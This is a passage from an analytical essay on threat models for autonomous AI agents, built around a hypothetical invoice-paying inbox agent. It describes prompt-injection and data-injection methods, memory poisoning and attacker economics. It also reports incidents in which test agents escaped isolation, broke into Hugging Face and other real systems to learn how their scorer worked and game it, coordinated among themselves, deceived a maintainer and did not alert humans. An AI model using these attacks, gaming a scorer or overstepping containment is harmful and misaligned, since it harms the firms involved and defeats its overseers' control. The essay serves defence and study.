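Learning is a better explanation for this shortfall than differences between scenarios, because the attacking agents shared what they found. After trying their initial strategies, the Gemini 4 Argon attackers checked the list of best results more often than weaker attackers did and concentrated on promising approaches sooner. Differences between scenarios can't explain the shortfall because the attackers would break the easy scenarios first and be left with the hard ones, which would keep resistance above 74%.

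Luck may also have played a part, since small counts can vary a lot by chance. The attackers broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and 21 more in the next 170, when a constant rate would have produced about 13 more. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the formula fits almost perfectly. Resistance of 34% after 150 tries implies 10% after 320, which is what the researchers found. The attempts still may not have been independent, because the effects of learning and of differences between scenarios could have cancelled each other out.

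Putting more attempts into one message also won't necessarily help an attacker. Unit 42 found a page with 24 separate injection attempts. If these were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 11% of the time. But an agent reads them together, and one clumsy attempt may make it more likely to reject the rest.

### When attackers get caught

The formula assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that the firm notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited patience, his chance of ever succeeding is:

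p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 0.5%, a patient attacker is almost certain to succeed eventually if the firm never notices his failures. If it notices 1% of them, his chance falls to a third. If it notices 5%, his chance falls to 9%, so even a detector that misses 95% of failed attacks is useful.

This works only if the firm can shut him out. Blocking his email address achieves little when he can open another account in a minute. It is better to recognise his method, so that attacks from the next account fail too. The inbox agent also has to report every planted instruction it ignores, so that the clerk has a chance to respond before a later attempt works.

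### A fraudster's balance sheet

Success rates alone don't determine whether an attack is worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own effort. Query counts can be a poor measure of that effort. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

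A hypothetical fraudster wants inbox agents to pay a false invoice for $1,900. The figures are illustrative, except the $150 tool subscription, which Proofpoint reported. He keeps $950 of each payment, because banks recover some of the money and accomplices take a share. The subscription and $400 worth of his time bring his costs to $550. Each email that reaches an agent has a 0.5% chance of success.

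In the last plan, he first buys a copy of the agent and practises on it, which costs another $500. About 460 attempts give him a 90% chance of finding a wording that works. That wording then succeeds at one firm in ten, because the others have different instructions, filters or payment rules.

| Plan | Expected takings | Costs | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 emails to one firm with an agent, stopping after the first payment | $374 | $550 | −$176 |
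| One email to each of 1,000 firms, all with agents | $4,750 | $550 | $4,200 |
| One email to each of 1,000 firms, 50 of them with agents | $238 | $550 | −$312 |
| Practice first, then one email to each of 1,000 firms, all with agents | $85,500 | $1,050 | $84,450 |

Persistently attacking one small firm loses money, so the inbox agent's owner has more to fear from mass mailings than from a fraudster who targets her specifically. That would change if the agent's limit were raised to $200,000 per payment, because even one success in several hundred attempts would then repay months of work.

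The third plan may help explain why the attacks found so far are so crude. As long as few firms use agents with access to money, a fraudster who emails firms at random wastes most of his effort. Google similarly says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects attacks to become larger and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and criminals use their own agents to automate the work. Criminals may take a while to adopt agents, however. Sophos, a security company that monitors underground forums, found in 2026 that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their toolkits.

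The balance sheet leaves out the risk of arrest and the alternative on which the objection depends, which is defrauding people instead. If one human clerk in 100 would pay the same false invoice, 1,000 emails to clerks would bring in $9,500, twice as much as the second plan, so a sensible fraudster who had to choose would target people. But he can target both by hiding instructions for an agent in the invoice he sends to a clerk. The extra text takes almost no effort to add, though it might help a mail filter catch the email. The existence of easier crimes therefore protects agents less than it first appears to.

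### One attack, many copies

Attackers gain so much by practising first because many firms use the same model and so share its weaknesses. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory demonstration in which Gibney sent an email with hidden instructions to an unprotected summarizer. The attack worked every time. The result doesn't apply to well-defended products, but it shows why an average success rate can mislead. A low average may mean that every attack occasionally works, or that most attacks never work and a few nearly always do.

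Suppose 1,000 firms each receive one email, and the average success rate is 0.5%. If the agents fail independently, about five firms pay. If all the agents respond identically, one wording in 200 makes all 1,000 firms pay, and the rest fail everywhere. Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, but the second is much worse for a bank or insurer that covers all of them, because it could lose $1.9 million in one night. Real agents fall somewhere in between, since firms give them different instructions and tools.

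Attackers can also reuse what they learn without copying an attack word for word. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash with no prepared strategies. When the attacker started afresh in every scenario, the defender resisted all 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios, that figure fell to 5%. For a weaker attacker, reusing strategies reduced resistance from 91% to 61%. The scenarios involved different tools and tasks, so the attackers were learning about the model rather than about one task.

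A fraudster who can practise on his own copy also avoids much of the detection described earlier, because his failures never reach the firm and the clerk sees only the finished attack. If he practises through a company's online service, that company may still notice hundreds of suspicious attempts and close his account. If the inbox agent runs on an open-weight model, he can download the model and practise unobserved.

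Shared models also make it easier to fix a flaw everywhere at once. When Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its servers, it protected every customer without their having to install anything. An alert from one firm can help protect the others. Firms that run their own copies of an open-weight model lose this advantage because each must install the repair itself.

A patch rarely stops attacks for good, because attackers can look for another wording. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company can't solve this problem once and move on. But each patch forces attackers to search again, and an attack is less profitable if it works only briefly. If 100 firms each pay a false invoice of $1,900 every night, a flaw that stays open for a week costs them $1.33 million, while one that is fixed after the first night costs them $190,000.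 Whether it is fixed that quickly depends on how soon one of the firms recognises the payment as fraud and tells the vendor.

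## What a threat model for an autonomous agent must contain

How much a fraudster can gain by emailing an autonomous agent depends on how many emails he can send, whether he can practise on a copy of the agent, and how soon somebody notices him. A threat model must specify all three, because a defence that stops one email from a stranger may fail against a thousand from someone who has a copy of the agent. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could usually leave these details out.

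### The rules of the classifier game

In the usual classifier experiment, a researcher takes a random picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels slightly, within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier then mislabels the picture. In a 2018 critique, Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences followed these rules, often without stating them, and asked whether anyone would attack a real system this way.

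Researchers should state whether the attacker needs to cause a particular error or any error will do, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the attacker can change. They should also state whether the attacker must start from a given input, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and whether the game repeats.

The constraints on attackers vary a great deal between real cases. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. His viewers will put up with heavy cropping as long as they can follow the fight, so he must preserve the content but doesn't need to hide the change. A spammer writes his message from scratch, so he has no original to preserve, and the message only has to deliver the advertisement.

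Gilmer and colleagues also asked for at least one convincing real example for each set of rules. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make an invisible change, and found none. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can knock over a stop sign, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They don't need to alter the sign subtly so that the car misreads it, as many papers described. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down.

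A model that withstands attacks under one set of rules for the attacker may fail completely under another. The best defence of the time for a classifier of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes to the images. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, and the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries.

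Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a defence which adds ordinary errors should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. His criterion suits agents well, since many firms run the same model and a fraudster can reuse any attack that works.

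### The same questions for an agent

| | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A changed state of the world, such as a payment, a leaked file or a deleted record |
| What the attacker can change | The pixels of one picture, within a small limit | Anything the agent will read, including mail, web pages, tool results and its own notes |
| Starting point | A random picture that the attacker did not choose | Whatever the attacker cares to write, sent when it suits him |
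| Whom the attack must get past | A person comparing the picture with the original | Filters, a user who reads the agent's report, and anyone who checks the log |
| Length | One input and one output | A long task with many inputs, and memory that lasts into later tasks |
| Who attacks | Whoever supplies the picture | A user, an outside author, the maker of a tool or another agent |
| Useful knowledge | The model's parameters, or its answers to test inputs | Also the agent's instructions, tools and data format, and the owner's routines |
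| Order of play | The defender publishes a model and the attacker responds | The owner deploys the agent, attackers probe it for months, and both sides adapt |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly limits its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to agents whose actions cause persistent changes outside the agent system itself. The request excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

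An agent's threat model also needs parts that the classifier experiments did not, because only a label was at stake in those experiments. It should list the assets, meaning whatever the owner could lose, and the agent's privileges. The same planted sentence costs the firm nothing if the inbox agent can only draft replies, but $1,900 if it can make payments. The threat model should also mark the boundaries between trusted and untrusted content, and state how long an attack can persist after the hostile message is gone and how the owner would recover, for example by asking the bank to return the money.

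### False facts instead of orders

Most defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that agents also need to separate trusted data from untrusted data. For example, an email reaches the model as a record in which the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the subject and body. Choi and colleagues call the address trusted and the body untrusted. "Trusted" here means only that the software produced the data, since a genuine address can belong to an attacker.

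In agent data injection, the attacker writes text in an untrusted field that imitates the layout of trusted data, and the model mistakes it for trusted data. For example, a fraudster could send the inbox agent an email whose body appears to contain a second email, in which a supplier the firm knows confirms a new account number. The text contains no instructions. The agent keeps paying bills as the firm asked, and even follows an instruction to accept changes only from known suppliers, but it wrongly believes that the supplier sent the new account number.

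Choi and colleagues express the difference in a pair of formulas. Let M be the model, I the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and a the attacker's text. When someone successfully plants an instruction,

M(I, D_T, D_U + a) ≈ M(I + a, D_T, D_U)

so the model behaves almost as if the attacker had written part of its instructions. In agent data injection,

M(I, D_T, D_U + a) ≈ M(I, D_T + a, D_U)

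and it behaves as if the software had vouched for the attacker's text. A model that separated I from the data perfectly would still be exposed to the second attack. Choi and colleagues classify it as a kind of indirect prompt injection, although it plants no instruction.

A conventional program would not make this mistake, because it reads the layout by strict rules and treats the whole body as one piece of text. A language model only estimates where one record ends and the next begins, so even an inexact imitation can fool it.

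The researchers demonstrated three attacks on commercial or publicly available agents. A planted product review made browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, press a "Buy Now" button while trying to open more reviews. A comment on a public software project appeared to come from a maintainer, and coding agents ran the command it recommended. In the third attack, a description of proposed code contained a false record of a check, and the agent merged the code as though it had already reviewed it. The inbox agent might similarly treat an invoice as though it had already matched it to a purchase order.

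Several of these products asked for approval before acting, but that gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's request did not say which button the agent was about to press. The coding agents displayed their reasoning, which looked sensible because it followed from the false information. A developer would have caught the third attack by checking the code herself, but she was using the agent so that she didn't have to check it.

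The Hacker News reports that the imitation worked across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 31% to 43% of attempts on structured records and in a third to all of attempts on web pages. One of the six was Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted 99.5% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be good at rejecting planted instructions and still be bad at noticing forged facts. Planted instructions succeeded in less than 1% of tests against the strongest defences built for agents, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%.

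These were demonstrations, and The Hacker News found no public report of a criminal using the method. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the agent lays out its data. They recovered the format of every product they attacked, though this took more work when the format existed only on the vendor's servers. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it labels each button with a random code that an outsider can't predict. Unlike the data format, such a code is a good secret in the sense of Kerckhoffs' principle, because the software constantly replaces it.

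Agent data injection also affects how a threat model should define a successful attack. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within bounds, defines the attacker's objective as inducing actions beyond those in the user's prompt. But a developer who tells an agent to review code and merge it if it is sound has asked for the merge, so the attack with the false record arguably doesn't count under this definition. The inbox agent's owner told it to pay invoices, so she has the same problem and needs to define a successful attack by where the money went.

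### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, or search a store of documents and add what they find to the prompt. Memory poisoning attacks put false or hostile content into these notes or documents so that it affects the agent later. OWASP lists memory poisoning as a risk for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes its effects as false knowledge, biased reasoning and hidden behaviour that can spread across sessions or to other agents.

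Suppose a fraudster posing as a paper supplier sends the inbox agent one email in March, and the agent notes the supplier's "new" bank account. In April the real supplier sends an invoice for $1,900, and the agent looks up its note and pays the fraudster. A filter that examines April's mail will find nothing wrong. If the supplier bills this amount weekly and nobody notices for six weeks, the firm loses $11,400.

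EchoLeak had a similar delay, since the planted email did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question.

A note can also lose the evidence of where it came from. If the agent shortens "An unknown sender claims that the supplier has changed banks" to "supplier's account: new number", the claim looks like something the firm established itself. The same can happen when an agent's software replaces a long history with a summary. A threat model should therefore treat the agent's notes as untrusted if any of their source material was untrusted, even though the agent wrote them.

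Recovery is also harder. Deleting the March email leaves the note in place, and deleting the note does not correct the payment records or replies that relied on it. The clerk needs to know which message led to each note and which later actions used it. She can't rely on the agent to tell her, because it may still be treating the note as true. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga similarly advises companies to keep logs where agents cannot reach them and to verify an agent's account of its own actions.

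### An agent as a graph of components

An email may pass through several pieces of software before it causes a payment. One program extracts text from a scanned invoice, the language model decides what to do, a second model may check the decision, and the payment software contacts the bank. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) represents such a system as a graph, in which each component is a node and each arrow, or edge, carries one component's output to the next.

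They give every edge a weight, λ, to show how much of an attack gets that far. For an edge e that carries output c,

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

where AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if every later component did whatever c implied, with no further attack on those components. Suppose the program that reads scanned invoices passes on a false account number 80% of the time. The weight on its outgoing edge is 0.8. If the model acts on half of those, the next weight is 0.4, and if the payment software stops three-quarters of the remainder, the last is 0.1. The owner can see how much each component reduces the danger, and she needn't measure the earlier steps again when she changes a later one.

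Wu, Shah and colleagues built 200 test tasks on imitation shopping, classified-advert and discussion sites. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could alter only his own text or picture. In one setup, a separate program described each picture for an agent based on GPT-4o. After the researchers made tiny changes to the attacker's picture, 92% of the descriptions contained his false content, and the agent carried out his goal in 31% of tasks.

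An evaluator is a model that checks the agent's work and can prompt it to try again. Adding one lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the attack could not reach the evaluator. When the evaluator also received the corrupted description, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes gave bad advice. Attacking the evaluator alone succeeded in 8% of tasks, even though the agent received only clean descriptions. A component that scored possible actions before the agent chose one gave similar results, with an attack success rate of 26% when the component was clean and 38% when it was attacked.

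The models are old, and a gap of five percentage points is only about ten tasks in 200, so some of it may be due to chance. The 8% result is stronger evidence that a checker can create a new vulnerability, because that attack would have had no target without the evaluator. For the inbox agent, a second model that reads the same forged invoice gives less protection than its accuracy on genuine invoices suggests. A program that compares the account number with a list never reads the invoice's text, so a fraudster can't use that text to mislead it.

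The study also offers a possible example of the attacker Gilmer and colleagues were looking for, one who needs a change to be invisible. A seller who slightly alters his product photo is hard to catch and can deny it, so he benefits from stealth, though he doesn't strictly need it. Planted text, a simpler method, succeeded against the GPT-4o agent in 40% of tasks, compared with 10% for altered pictures when no separate program described them.

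### Writing out the inbox agent's threat model

Published threat models differ on what to trust. Choi and colleagues assume that tools and the services behind them are honest, although strangers may write some of the content. *Agent-Sentry* trusts the user, the agent's standing instructions and the software around the model. But it assumes that any tool that connects to an outside service or acts on the outside world may be compromised, and so may the language model once it has read hostile data. It also excludes attacks that alter content in transit over the network. A defence could pass its tests under the first set of assumptions and fail under the second, so an owner comparing two products has to compare their assumptions too.

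When the owner lists the inbox agent's privileges, they find two gaps. First, the $2,000 limit applies to each payment, but nothing limits the number of payments, so about thirty false invoices could empty a $60,000 account in a night. Second, the agent can edit the supplier records, so a fraudster could trick it into adding their account and then paying it as a known supplier. The threat model below closes both gaps. Its figures are illustrative.

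| Part | What the firm states |
|---|---|
| Assets | $60,000 in the account the agent pays from, the price list and contracts, accurate supplier records, and the safety of the people the firm writes to |
| Privileges | The agent can read all mail and shared files, write to anyone, keep notes, and pay invoices under $2,000 to confirmed accounts, up to $10,000 a night |
| Trusted | The owner's instructions, the software that runs the tools, the bank's own records, and the list of confirmed accounts, which only the clerk can change |
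| Untrusted | Everything that outsiders write in messages, attachments and files, the agent's notes, and anything the model produces after reading these |
| Attackers covered | Anyone who can send the firm email, including a criminal who controls a real supplier's mailbox, and other companies' agents |
| Attackers' goals | To take money, obtain confidential files, corrupt records or use the firm's mailbox to deceive others |
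| Attackers' knowledge | The model, the agent's full instructions and its data format, with a private copy to practise on |
| Attackers' limits | Any number of emails over any period, but no login to the firm's systems and no control over the clerk's phone calls |
| First guarantee | No email can make the agent pay an account that the clerk has not confirmed |
| Second guarantee | The agent cannot pay out more than $10,000 in a night, whatever it has read |
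| Recovery | Within a day of finding a hostile message, the clerk can trace what it affected and restore the notes and records |

The firm can't guarantee that its price list will stay secret. The agent can read the list and write to strangers, and software that blocks the file as an attachment won't catch every message that gives the prices in its text. As long as the agent has both privileges, secrecy depends on the model's resistance to attack. The owner can accept that risk or move the list to a folder the agent can't open. For the same reason, she can't guarantee that nobody will use the firm's mailbox to phish its customers.

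The first guarantee doesn't stop a real supplier from cheating, for example by sending every invoice twice in the hope that the agent pays both. This requires no planted text or knowledge of AI. Gilmer and colleagues described the equivalent for classifiers, an attacker who changes nothing and waits for an ordinary mistake. The second guarantee limits the damage to $10,000 a night, and the firm knows which supplier to sue.

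The threat model also doesn't cover an employee who misuses the agent, a thief with the administrator's password, or a clerk who confirms a false account because she dialled the number in the email. Other threats it doesn't cover are a poisoned software update like the one that affected LiteLLM, a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave, and a vandal who sends so much mail that the agent falls behind with the real invoices. It also doesn't cover an agent that oversteps its instructions without being attacked.

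Ordinary software enforces both payment guarantees, so a tester can have unlimited attempts at breaking them. Any claim that depends on the model needs to specify a number of attempts. For example, the vendor might claim that a skilled attacker with 500 tries has less than a 5% chance of extracting the price list. The tester should also compare attackers of different strength. If attackers who have read the agent's instructions do worse than those who haven't, the test is probably flawed, since the better-informed attackers could always ignore what they know. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence of an incomplete evaluation.

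### Comparison with NIST and OWASP guidance

NIST's 2026 request divides the new risks from agents into three classes. The first is attacks through hostile data, either during training or while the model is working. The second is models with planted backdoors, and the third is models that act harmfully even though nobody has tampered with them. The inbox agent's threat model covers only hostile data that arrives while the agent is working. NIST also asks about undoing an agent's actions and about the other parties an agent deals with, including people who never chose to use it. An owner thinking only about her own losses could easily forget them.

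Later guidance from NIST is closer to the guarantees in the table. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes design principles that NIST published in October 2026. They call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for records that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as the firm does by keeping the list of confirmed accounts outside the agent's control. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

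The month's other document, from NIST and two US security agencies, covers incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so they don't qualify. The distinction helps a developer find out whether its model departs from its orders unprompted. It is less useful to the clerk who finds that the price list has gone to a stranger. She doesn't yet know why it was sent, so her response plan should start from what happened and leave the cause until later.

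OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. The table below applies six of its categories to the inbox agent, using the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| OWASP category | What it means for the inbox agent | What the owner still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email redirects the agent | What a redirected agent must still be unable to do |
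| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent pays a false invoice with its real payment tool | The limits per payment and per night |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent misuses the bank access the firm gave it | Whether it needs that access all the time |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A poisoned update reaches the agent's software | Who checks updates, since the threat model leaves them out |
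| Unexpected code execution | Nothing at present, because the agent has no tool for running code | Whether to add such a tool later |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note outlasts the email that caused it | Who reviews the notes, and how often |

Lists like these may be too broad to guide a decision. Their categories overlap. The fraud with the paper supplier's account involves a poisoned memory, a misused payment tool and misused bank access, so the owner can't work out how many problems she has by counting categories. Other guidance is broader still. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that joint advice issued in spring 2026 by the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Almost anything that could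 go wrong with an agent fits at least one of these.

NIST concedes part of the objection in its request, noting that not every threat applies to every agent and asking how to assess a particular agent. It is also preparing separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, which should narrow the choice a little.

The lists are still useful for finding omissions. An owner who thinks only about hostile email may not consider who updates the agent's software until she sees the supply chain category. But a small firm can't set its priorities from a list written for hospitals, banks and software companies, because the list doesn't include the firm's own assets or limits.

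Suppose the owner has time for one change this week. She could cap the nightly payments, buy a filter that detects planted instructions, or move the price list. OWASP's categories give her a reason to do all three. Her own threat model shows that one bad night could cost $60,000 without a cap and $10,000 with one, even if the model is completely fooled. She should therefore set the cap first. Whether she moves the price list or buys the filter next depends on the list's value to a competitor, which only she can estimate.

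## When the agent itself is the source of the harm

One night, a firm's inbox agent emails the confidential price list to an outside address, and a clerk finds the message in the log the next morning. She can restrict access to the file and warn the owner immediately, but the right way to prevent another leak depends on why the agent sent the list. The firm's threat model assumes that an outsider caused the leak, which is only one possible explanation.

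### Four causes of the same leak

If an agent sends a firm's confidential price list to someone outside the firm, an outsider may have hijacked it with an email telling it to forward the list. An employee may have misused it by telling it to send the list to a competitor he is about to join. The agent may have made a mistake, such as attaching the confidential list when a customer had asked for the public one. Or it may have overstepped, meaning it pursued its task or some other goal beyond its authority. For example, suppose the owner told it to settle a dispute with a shipping company by morning, the company asked to see the firm's prices first, and the agent sent them even though its instructions said the list was confidential. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls unsanctioned actions by AI systems "genie behavior".

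The records may show why the agent sent the list. If the agent read an email asking for the list ten minutes before sending it, the clerk will suspect hijacking, while a typed request from an employee points to misuse. Mistakes and overstepping are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the log shows an attachment that nobody asked the agent to steal. The difference lies in what the agent knew. It made a mistake if it confused two files, but it overstepped if it identified the file correctly, noted that it was confidential and sent it anyway.

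The owner, or more likely the vendor, can test a suspicion by rerunning the agent on a sealed copy of the mailbox and changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | What the records would show | Change that should stop the leak in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An outsider's text that asks for the list or makes sending it look correct | Removing that text |
| Misuse | A request from someone entitled to use the agent | Removing the request |
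| Mistake | A false assumption, such as which file is confidential | Correcting the assumption |
| Overstepping | Signs that the agent had the right facts and went ahead | Giving it a permitted way to finish the task |

A model's output varies between runs, so one rerun proves little. If the agent leaks the list in 60 of 100 reruns with the suspicious email and in none of 100 without it, the email was almost certainly part of the cause. Rare behaviour is harder to study. If the agent leaks nothing in 100 exact reruns, we can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3%, by the statistical rule used earlier for cars.

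A customer can't answer every question this way, because only the developer has the training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do.

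OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that agents got out through flaws in a shared internal service. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used login details that others had accidentally exposed online, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Separately, agents compromised some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

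Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of those 700, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest.

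Judging by their written reasoning, the agents' motive came from the test itself. Many were assigned tasks that nobody could complete through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out another way to produce the required answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

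Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators identified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on solutions, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding them online.

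The agents attacked another company largely to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The conclusion about motive is less certain than the number of agents. An AI model sorted the 100 agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Much of their analysis came from agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model. The number of agents is based on the board's own messages. The investigators traced a sample of 100 and estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity.

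The evidence rules out an ordinary mistake. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found agents that noted the attack was outside their task, but none that concluded OpenAI had intended it. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, but none that did.

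Hijacking may also have contributed. Agents on the board gave one another assignments, which the recipients may have treated as instructions, and 25 of the 100 agents gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining. When one agent oversteps, the assignments it gives to other agents can therefore act much like prompt injections.

### What the incident adds to a threat model

An owner who lists possible attackers would probably not think to include copies of her own agent. She also needs to consider what the copies share. OpenAI separated its agents from one another but gave them all access to the same service, which they used to communicate. If her firm ran one agent for invoices and another for customer enquiries, the two could communicate through a shared notes folder.

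The list of assets to protect also changes. A thief wants money or secrets, but the agents at OpenAI sought information about how someone would judge their work. For the inbox agent, that information would include the clerk's rules for deciding which log entries to read. The owner might never have thought those rules worth protecting.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent and know when to do so. OpenAI's staff had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, an alert led them to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service to communicate, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity made the service unavailable on July 4. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, but it didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity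 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's and AISI's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

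The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, reasoning in two of them that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

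Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which would make most of them mistakes. But according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic later revised this diagnosis and found that the models' reasoning had been biased. If a model's reasoning tends towards whatever conclusion lets it continue, a false assumption in that reasoning is weak evidence of an honest mistake. The clerk should be equally careful with an agent's explanation that it thought the price list was public.

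In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

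Faulty prompts led some of AISI's agents to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. The prompts also didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. But these faults can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI has not established when the agents' reasoning treated the events as real.

These tests can't show how often a customer's agent would take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. AISI counted a wider range of actions, and its runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left.

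### Can one threat model cover all four causes?

AISI concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. OpenAI similarly advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls around them. Both recommendations support treating the model as untrusted whatever its motives, which lets one threat model cover all four causes. For example, a payment cap works equally well against a fraudster, a dishonest employee, a mistake and an agent that oversteps. An agent can also cause harm without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent that broke into the company's systems "wasn't trying to break things".

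The inbox agent's threat model needs only a small change to meet this standard for payments. The nightly payment cap already holds whatever the cause. The other payment guarantee is that no email can make the agent pay an unconfirmed account. The owner can delete the reference to email, because the software would block any payment to an unconfirmed account, whether or not an email prompted it.

The opposing view is that an agent with its own aims is a different kind of threat from an outside attacker. The firm's threat model assumes that attackers can't log in to its systems, but the agent is always logged in. It also sees the clerk's replies and writes the summaries she relies on. The agent needs no planted input to cause harm, so a filter on incoming mail wouldn't stop it.

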